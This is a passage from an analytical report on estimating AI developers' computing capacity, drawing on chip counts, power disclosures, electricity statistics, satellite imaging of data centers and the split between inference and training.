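The other main assumption is that OpenAI meant IT power. Its reported cloud spending supports this for 2025, but the match is weaker for 2024. OpenAI's 2024 spending of $6.8 billion implies about 506,000 H100e at the end of that year, some 30% more than the power figure implies, although the two intervals overlap. Rounding also affects the early figures more. A disclosed 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, an error of up to 25%, whereas the rounding error in the 1.9 GW figure is less than 3%.

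Nvidia gave vaguer corroboration in its annual report, disclosing that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 13% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

OpenAI has not disclosed an equivalent figure for 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of December.

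### The five largest US developers

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the capacity that five developers used for research, training and inference combined. Two of the five, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), are divisions of larger companies. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. The 2024 figures for the developers other than OpenAI come from Epoch AI's documentation and are rougher.

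| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

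The 2025 estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, about four times the total a year earlier. If the deployment lag was one quarter, that is 38% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide. If the lag was two quarters, the share would be about half, or somewhat less because the longer lag would also reduce the Google and Meta estimates.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its chip counts are public. Its Colossus 1 site had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, for a total of 554,000 H100e. The remaining uncertainty is how much capacity the company rented elsewhere and whether any of the next 110,000 GPUs were running by December. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher central estimate of 635,000.

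Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity uses a figure from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about 52% of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per MW, and the rest to Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, which average 977. The weighted average is about 865 H100e per MW, and multiplying it by the estimated power gives 1.19 million H100e.

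Anthropic's cloud spending fits that estimate less well than its chip count does. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo gives it 74% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Trainium and TPU chips are cheaper to rent, but Epoch AI doesn't settle whether these factors explain the gap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, or about 660,000 H100e. The model implies that it had roughly 820,000 Trainium2 chips four months earlier, a plausible number for a fleet that was still growing.

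### Why the Google and Meta estimates are loosest

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the fleet. For DeepMind and MSL, it is also about how much of the parent company's fleet the lab gets, which neither Google nor Meta discloses.

Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100e owned by Google and estimates that 69% of it was running, or 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. But the cloud business also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to companies, so some of that half belongs to DeepMind. The model assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

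(0.5 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.57) = 46% of 3.4 million, or about 1.6 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Google hasn't explained whether the officer's "half" refers to power, spending or computing capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's total goes to DeepMind for training alone. Epoch AI thinks this is hard to reconcile with Google's own split, because training and serving Gemini to consumers would together leave little capacity for Google's other products.

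Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) used about half of the running capacity, with an interval of 33% to 80%. Meta uses the rest to select advertisements and rank posts. The estimate also includes a small allowance for rented chips. The split is based partly on analysts' passing remarks on a podcast.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not generative AI. Most of its AI spending could still have gone to MSL, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. For example, if 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the 30% that wasn't AI would all count as core. That would leave 21% for AI in the core business, which is 30% of the AI total. MSL could then have had the other 70% of Meta's AI spending.

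These two intervals are wide enough to leave the ranking uncertain. DeepMind may have had more capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025, or less than Anthropic.

### Models that run in another company's cloud

Anthropic's row in the table includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, but OpenAI's row probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from those chips.

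If the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models equal 25% of OpenAI's own capacity, the table omits about 435,000 H100e, because it has no row for Microsoft. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the upper limit at 50%. OpenAI has received no revenue from the models Microsoft hosts since a renegotiation in April, so its accounts will be even less useful for estimating this capacity.

The same activity was smaller for Anthropic in 2025. Its cloud partners reportedly received a revenue share of $360 million. From this, Epoch AI infers that sales through their platforms were about $1 billion and used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing capacity. The proportion may be rising, since OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying OpenAI's accounting rules to Anthropic would reduce Anthropic's annualized revenue by about a quarter.

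Adding a supplier's disclosure to a customer's creates the opposite risk, double counting. CoreWeave's largest customer provided 45% of its revenue in early 2026, and its second largest provided 20%. Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave's 850 MW and OpenAI's 1.9 GW therefore overlap, because both include the capacity OpenAI rents directly from CoreWeave and any that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave for OpenAI's use.

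Estimates for different dates can also overlap. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, so adding Anthropic's mid-2026 capacity to SpaceXAI's end-of-2025 capacity would count the site's roughly 300,000 H100e twice.

### Anthropic's share-offering documents

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, provides newer first-hand figures, mostly in dollars. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Of that, $5.6 billion fell in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most of the half-year total went to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts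 the third-quarter cost at nearly $10 billion.

Spending shows that the fleet is growing quickly, but it is a poor measure of the fleet's size because prices vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's long contracts from late 2025 cost about $1.34 per H100e-hour. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If those are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At the lower price, $10 billion would rent 3.4 million H100e for a quarter; at the higher price, it would rent 1 million.

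Anthropic's first Colossus agreements cost $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's S-1 (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing for a single quarter in the amended filing.

Drawing on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's power at 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027, compared with 1.4 GW in 2025. At the efficiency of the 2025 fleet, 5 GW would be about 4.3 million H100e. The 2026 figure is a target for a year that has not ended, so it can't yet replace the estimate for December 2025.

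The largest numbers in the S-1 are for capacity that mostly doesn't exist yet. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. The two overlap, as Global Data Center Hub points out, and Anthropic left the combined total blank in its first filing. Press accounts give different totals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Forlini gives $542 to $567 billion, and Downing gives $800 billion.

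Some of this capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

### Contracted capacity and undefined units

CoreWeave reports both contracted and active power, and the two can differ widely. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management gave 2.9 GW of contracted power and 590 MW of active power. Using the contracted figure as the size of the fleet would have overstated it almost fivefold. By mid-2026, CoreWeave had 3.7 GW contracted, and the ratio of contracted to active power had fallen to about 2.5. Other announcements give only the larger kind of figure. The "up to 5GW" that Anthropic reported securing from Amazon was a ceiling on future deliveries.

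Order backlogs have the same problem. CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That equals about nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate, and much of the backlog depends on data centers that CoreWeave has not opened yet.

Even a figure for running capacity may be hard to interpret. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of "nameplate compute capacity" for March 2026, when Colossus 1 and 2 had about 450,000 GPUs. Based on Epoch AI's wattage figures, those GPUs need about 0.83 GW of IT power. The difference could be cooling, spare capacity or rounding, and it isn't clear from SpaceX's label which. A regime that relied on companies' declarations would have to specify the type of power, the date and the chips covered, and none of the voluntary disclosures gives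 all three.

Companies also choose what to disclose and when. CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts just as its chip mix became harder to infer. When OpenAI wrote to its investors, it had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year, but never confirmed that it did.

Many developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate their computing capacity. Epoch AI says it knows little about how much capacity Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) initially covers only the largest US developers, so it has no comparable figures for China's leading laboratories.

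## Electricity data and images of buildings

AI chips draw a lot of power and sit in large buildings, so outsiders can look for them even where the owners disclose nothing. Most official electricity figures come from models of equipment sales rather than from meters, so they are indirect evidence. Images of buildings are more direct, but they show cooling equipment and substations, from which analysts have to work out which chips are inside.

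### How official bodies estimate electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, publishes the most widely used global estimates of data center electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, publishes estimates for the United States. Both build up the total from equipment:

1. Count the servers that vendors have shipped, and subtract those old enough to have been scrapped.
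2. Multiply the remaining servers by their average power draw, which depends on how busy they are and how much they draw when idle.
3. Add storage and networking equipment.
4. Add cooling and electrical losses, and multiply by the hours in a year.

The IEA takes its equipment data from the market research firm IDC, according to its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025). The Berkeley laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) also uses IDC data, along with figures from Omdia and S&P Global. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the IEA's 2025 model as an extension of the laboratory's method to the whole world. Agreement between the IEA's and the laboratory's estimates would therefore be weak evidence that either is correct.

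These models treat servers with accelerators separately because they draw far more power than conventional ones. Smith and colleagues also separate AI servers by workload. For 2030, they assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capability and inference servers at 20%, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If power draw rises linearly from idle to full load, an inference server averages 36% of its rated power and a training server 84%.

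Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is at the low end of the laboratory's previous range, partly because reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 were revised down. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh. Cutting forecast accelerator shipments by 15% lowers it to 578 TWh, and shortening the life of AI chips from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh. Raising the idle power and utilization of inference servers from 20% to 30% has a larger effect, increasing the projection to 782 TWh. Setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

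The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's breakdown for 2025, with 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centers and 330 TWh by all others. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% that year, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. In the United States, these data centers probably use about 2% of all electricity, or roughly 80 TWh.

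This split is by type of building, so the 330 TWh would include any AI chips in ordinary data centers, and the 155 TWh would include any conventional servers in AI-focused ones.

S&P Global estimates total data center electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% higher than the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes up to two thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. The rest probably comes from a difference in method, since S&P starts with data centers' capacity and assumes what share of it they use.

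Company reports cover only part of the electricity used by data centres. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) put the combined electricity use of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at 110 TWh in 2024. They had to derive Amazon's share from figures on its water demand. The four companies' total is just over a quarter of the 415 TWh that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives for data centres worldwide that year.

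Some governments collect electricity data directly. The US Energy Information Administration used a survey of commercial buildings to estimate that servers consumed about 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026). Ireland's statistics office publishes metered consumption for data centers, which use more than 20% of the country's electricity. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual energy reporting from data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power. But all of these figures combine AI with other computing.

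### From chips to terawatt-hours

The IEA's 155 TWh offers a rough test of the chip counts. The calculation for 2025 has five steps:

1. **Running chips.** About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, if the deployment lag was one quarter.
2. **Chip power.** Epoch AI's January total of 15 million H100e had a rated chip power of about 10 GW, or 670 W per H100e. At that rate, 16 million H100e draw 10.7 GW.
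3. **Facility power.** Doubling the chip power, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, gives 21.3 GW.
4. **Average over the year.** Far fewer chips were running in January than in December. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds that data center power needs roughly double each year. With steady doubling, the average for a year is 72% of the level at its end, or 15.4 GW.
5. **Hours and load factor.** The load factor is average draw as a share of capacity. Epoch AI puts it at 60% to 80% for large AI data centers. Taking the middle of that range:

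15.4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 ≈ 94 TWh

The IEA's figure is 1.6 times as high. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them could account for the difference.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 94 TWh |
| Load factor of 60% or 80% | 81 or 108 TWh |
| Deployment lag of two quarters (12 million H100e running) | 71 TWh |
| Power tripled during 2025 instead of doubling | 79 TWh |
| Facility power 2.9 times chip power | 137 TWh |

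The ratio of facility power to chip power affects the estimate most, and a ratio of two is probably too low. CoreWeave's figures imply that an H100 needs about 2.1 times its rated power once the other IT equipment is included. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses at full load, which raises the ratio to between 2.5 and 2.9. For racks of GB200s, the same method gives 2.1 to 2.4. Skipping the fourth step would also cause a large error, because it would treat the December fleet as if it had run all year and give 131 TWh.

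A ratio of 2.9 and a load factor of 80% would give 156 TWh, which matches the IEA's figure, but both values are at the top of their ranges. A difference in scope more likely explains much of the gap. The IEA's figure covers everything in an AI-focused building, including conventional servers and storage. Epoch AI's chip data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other vendors, so they omit older accelerators that may still be running.

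The IEA's growth rates also suggest that its total includes a lot of older equipment. By the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of "AI factories", the newest data centers designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months. At that rate, capacity at least doubles every year, whereas electricity use in all AI-focused data centers grew by only 50% in 2025.

The check would reveal a chip count that was several times too high, but it can't distinguish 12 million running H100e from 16 million, because the uncertainty about power is larger than that difference. The IEA's figure comes from a model that also starts from equipment shipments, not from a measurement, so the check mostly tests the assumptions about power and hours.

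Spencer and Singh provide a separate check on growth, based on analysts' estimates that production of high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. At 2,080 W per B200, that is about 12 million chips, or 30 million H100e. Continuing the recent sales trend would add about 33 million H100e in 2026, so memory supply leaves little room for sales to grow faster than the trend.

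### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

In November 2025, Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, an open database of large sites now called AI Data Centers. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for buildings like those they had already identified at an Amazon site in Indiana.

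Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans surround the building or sit on its roof, because the chips produce too much heat for indoor equipment alone. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, flank the building. A nearby substation connects it to the grid. Free, frequent images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

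Local permits provide some of the information that images can't. Diesel generators pollute, so operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is increasingly far below peak demand. Companies sometimes disclose more, as when Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report.

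Epoch AI converts the cooling equipment into IT power with a model that it fitted to specifications for hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion.

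Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Errors at new sites could be larger, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. Its additional analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Comparing several sources for one site helps catch such mistakes. Epoch AI has six sources for Abilene, with figures from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

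The last step is from IT power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated chip power × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 is the ratio of IT power to chip power in Nvidia's GB200 racks. A building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 48,000 GB200 GPUs, or 121,000 H100e. If the company hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying a quarter earlier.

An estimate of computing capacity can be badly wrong even when the power estimate behind it is right. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. The capacity estimate fell because Epoch AI changed its assumption about the chips at the site, replacing most of the Ascend 910Cs with a mixture that included older 910Bs and Nvidia's much weaker H20s.

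The same list of changes affects the Abilene comparison used to check CoreWeave's fleet. Epoch AI now gives 421 MW of IT power, instead of 590 MW, for the phase with about 510,000 H100e. That is about 2,100 W per GPU, so Abilene is no longer evidence that Blackwells need far more power than the figure used in the CoreWeave model. However, if Epoch AI calculated the power from the number of chips, or the number of chips from the power, the new ratio is just its own assumption about power per GPU.

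Images also give only indirect evidence that the chips are running. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI judged that 110,000 GB200s were operational at one site because the turbines looked connected, little construction was going on around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site. For some sites, Epoch AI also uses video and thermal images from drones.

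Outside checks on this work are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately. The IEA's satellite tracking is another source. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counts 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

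### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

Epoch AI's published coverage figure for November 2025 is a share of all the computing power that chipmakers had delivered, while its later figures are shares of deployed capacity.

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | | 26% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
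| December 3, 2026 | 99 (late November) | 46% |

The July figures come from Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, who reports that the sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e and accounted for 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. If all 12 million were running, the world total would be:

12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million H100e

A world total of 44 million H100e at the end of July is far too high. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June, gives 5.2 million operational H100e at the covered sites on March 31, compared with 20.2 million worldwide. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world total would have reached about 28 million by the end of July. It would have had to more than double in four months to reach 44 million.

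The 12 million H100e therefore almost certainly includes planned capacity. Liang describes the sites as operating or under construction, and Epoch AI's database contains projections for unfinished buildings. If the 27% refers only to running chips, the covered sites had about 7.5 million H100e in operation in July, and the other 4.5 million or so were not yet online.

Even with the right numerator, this division would not give an independent estimate of the world total. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing its sites with its own chip sales data, so the division only returns the total from sales. The March denominator of 20.2 million H100e is almost the same as the number sold by the end of 2025, as it would be if chips took one quarter to deploy.

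The share of running capacity covered by Epoch AI's database rose from 27% to 44% in about two months, much faster than construction could have changed it. Most of the increase must have come from adding sites that Epoch AI had not previously included. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports an expansion of the project on September 16. The latest coverage estimate is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so 21% to 70% of running capacity could be at sites outside the database.

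The 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The five largest have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the total, and about 4.9 million H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest, with 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 83% as much power as Colossus 2 but 55% as much computing capacity.

### What meters and images miss

A utility's meter can't distinguish AI from video streaming or online banking, or inference from training. More detailed readings might help identify AI, since the IEA reports that the load in AI data centers, unlike conventional ones, repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. But it attributes such swings to both training and inference, so the swings alone would not show which one a site was doing.

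Utility data can also misstate a site's size. Operators often request larger grid connections than they need at first and fill the building gradually, so connection capacity overstates the running fleet. Electricity from onsite gas turbines never passes through a utility's meter. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Images work best for large new campuses. With some exceptions, Epoch AI includes only data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, and it notes that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Some large sites are also hard to measure. One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but these buildings have no obvious external fans, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Images also can't show who is using the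 chips, and developers' rental agreements for particular sites are often secret.

Chips in ordinary data centers are the hardest to find by either method. Ten thousand H100s need about 15 MW of IT power, which an operator could free up in an existing 100 MW building by removing older servers. The building would look the same from above, its electricity bill might hardly change, and it would probably still count as a non-AI data center in the IEA's split.

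## How much of the capacity runs inference

Sales figures, electricity data and images don't show whether chips are training models or serving them, so the inference share has to come from developers' own figures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have anything close to a public split between training and inference. Together they used about 18% of the computing power running at the end of 2025. This makes the inference share the least certain of the four factors.

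### Why the split is hard to define

Operators can move chips between jobs quickly. Forlini reports, citing Anthropic's share-offering documents, that the company spent years building software that assigns work to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips across several clouds. A developer with such software could switch chips from inference to research at night, when fewer customers are online, and switch them back in the morning. Any annual split between inference and other work is therefore an average that may not describe a particular day.

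Some work is also inference and training at once. The main case is reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and write code:

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program or another model grades the attempts.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

The first step is technically inference, because the weights stay fixed while the model produces tokens. Its share of the work depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. By a standard approximation, a model performs two operations per weight for each token it writes and six for each token it learns from. If it learns from everything it writes, writing accounts for 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25% of the operations. But writing is slow, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. If the chips reach 10% of their peak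 speed when writing and 40% when learning (invented but plausible figures), the time needed is proportional to 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 for writing and 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 for learning, so writing takes up 57% of the chips' time. A company that classifies work by purpose would count all of it as training.

Developers also use models to write training text for other models and to help with their own research. Parekh notes that Anthropic uses its current models to help build the next ones. The chips run inference for this work, just as they do when a customer uses a model, but the company would probably count the cost as research.

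Even when the categories are clear, inference's share depends on the unit of measurement. The Berkeley laboratory assumes that inference servers run at 20% utilization and training servers at 80%. On those assumptions, if half of all AI servers did inference, they would use 30% of the electricity and perform 20% of the operations. An estimate in H100e requires inference's share of capacity, which is closest to its share of servers.

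The shares below count work done for users, whether or not they pay, and leave out text that models generate for training or internal research.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI used reported figures for the whole of 2025 to estimate that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Applying that split to the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had in December gives 870,000 H100e for inference. Inference's share could have been higher by then, since it had been rising and the fleet had quadrupled in twelve months. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

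The share is higher if it includes the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, all of which do inference. If they equal 25% of OpenAI's own capacity, the inference share of the combined fleet is:

(0.50 + 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = 60%

At Epoch AI's upper limit of 50%, the share serving users would be 67%. So the share of computing behind OpenAI's models that serves users could be between half and two thirds, depending on whose chips one includes.

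Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is $55 for every $100 of revenue, but it includes training. A footnote in the filing regroups all of Anthropic's costs by function, and Parekh gives the results per $100 of revenue. The compute figure for 2025 in the table comes from Parekh's quarterly costs and growth rates.

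| Per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $201 | $55 |
| Cost of revenue | $88 | $14.60 |
| Research and development | $159 | $60 |
| Cost of revenue as a share of compute | 44% | 27% |

The functional lines include salaries and other expenses, so they add up to more than the compute total. The only computing in cost of revenue is the computing that serves paying customers. Anthropic puts training under research and development, and puts both the computing for free users and the fees it pays to cloud partners under sales and marketing.

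Paying customers therefore accounted for at most about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or slightly less if cost of revenue includes anything besides compute. Free users add an unknown amount. Downing reports that most of the compute spending went to research and development, so all users together accounted for less than half. The inference share was probably between a quarter and a half, lower than OpenAI's in 2025.

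Over the year, Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold and its total compute spending nearly quadrupled, but its cost of revenue only slightly more than doubled. Unless free use grew very quickly, inference took a smaller share of the compute budget even as demand for Anthropic's models surged. Rising use doesn't necessarily shift chips from training to inference, because a developer can serve each customer more efficiently and spend the extra revenue on research.

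These are shares of spending, though, and prices vary. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the $5 billion of expensive short-term computing was the main reason margins fell in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic bought that capacity mostly to serve customers, inference's share of spending would overstate its share of chips. The filing also gives revenue divided by compute spending, but that ratio doesn't show the split. It was 2.08 in the second quarter, or 48 cents of compute spending per dollar of revenue, and most of that spending was for research.

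### Google and Facebook before ChatGPT

Engineers at two of the largest operators published breakdowns of training and inference in 2022, when language models were a small part of their work. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) reports that inference took about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy use during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and training and research took the rest. *Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2022) reports that Facebook used 10% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference.

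One figure measures energy and the other power capacity, but both describe companies that used AI mainly to rank content, choose advertisements and improve products such as search. Billions of people used those products every day, while the models behind them were small and took little computing to train by today's standards. Both companies have since built large language model laboratories, which take about half of their running capacity and need far more computing for experiments and training.

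Use by the public has also grown enormously, so inference's share could now be higher or lower than the old splits. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's total capacity, which would leave at most 60% for inference, close to the earlier measurement. But Google's cloud customers also train models, and Epoch AI doubts the 40% figure.

### Recommendations, search, images and video

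Much of Meta's inference runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that these systems and frontier AI each used about half of the company's AI computing in mid-2025. The newer recommender systems are large transformers, like language models. Meta credits them with much of a 5% annual increase in time spent on Facebook and a 30% increase for videos on Instagram, which gives it a strong reason to keep using chips for them. Half of Meta's running fleet would be about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, although Meta had begun to favor frontier AI by then.

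Epoch AI's assumptions about DeepMind's share imply a similar figure for Google. About 730,000 H100e, or 43% of the roughly 1.7 million running outside Google's cloud business, would go to advertising, recommendations and other internal uses. Together, the two companies would use about 1.6 million H100e for such work, or about 10% of all H100e running worldwide.

Not all of this is inference, because companies also train recommender systems and update them as people's behavior changes. But Epoch AI's figures leave out Meta's own MTIA chips, which Meta first designed for recommendation inference. AI summaries in Google Search are harder to classify, since they are both a search feature and a use of a DeepMind model.

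Image and video generation, robotics and biology also use AI chips, but no public figures show how many. Epoch AI divides hyperscalers' chip use into cloud rental, internal laboratories, and products such as recommendations and search, and considers it "quite unclear" which is the largest. Cloud rental is the most opaque of the three. Google has given a figure for its cloud business's share of capacity, but it doesn't show what customers use the chips for.

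### The claim that inference is two thirds of AI computing

Chip companies and journalists often say that inference now makes up two thirds of AI computing. For example, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) quotes Cameron McCaskill, head of sales at the chip company Positron AI. McCaskill said inference had grown from 15% of "workloads" in 2023 to about two thirds, with training making up the rest, but gave no source. Positron sells servers for inference, so it benefits if buyers believe the figure.

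The likely origin is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte (2025). *Why AI's next phase will likely demand more computational power, not less*, published in November 2025, predicted that inference would account for roughly two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. McCaskill's figure for 2023 is less than half of Deloitte's, so McCaskill's may have come from another source. Neither set of figures fits well with Facebook's 70% in 2022, when recommender systems were already running at very large scale.

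"Workloads" is also a poor unit. If it means the number of jobs, a training run on 100,000 chips counts the same as a chatbot on eight chips. "Computing" could mean operations, electricity, spending or chips, and inference's share differs greatly depending on which is meant. On the Berkeley laboratory's utilization assumptions, if inference ran on two thirds of servers, it would perform only one third of the operations. To perform two thirds of the operations, it would need 89% of the servers.

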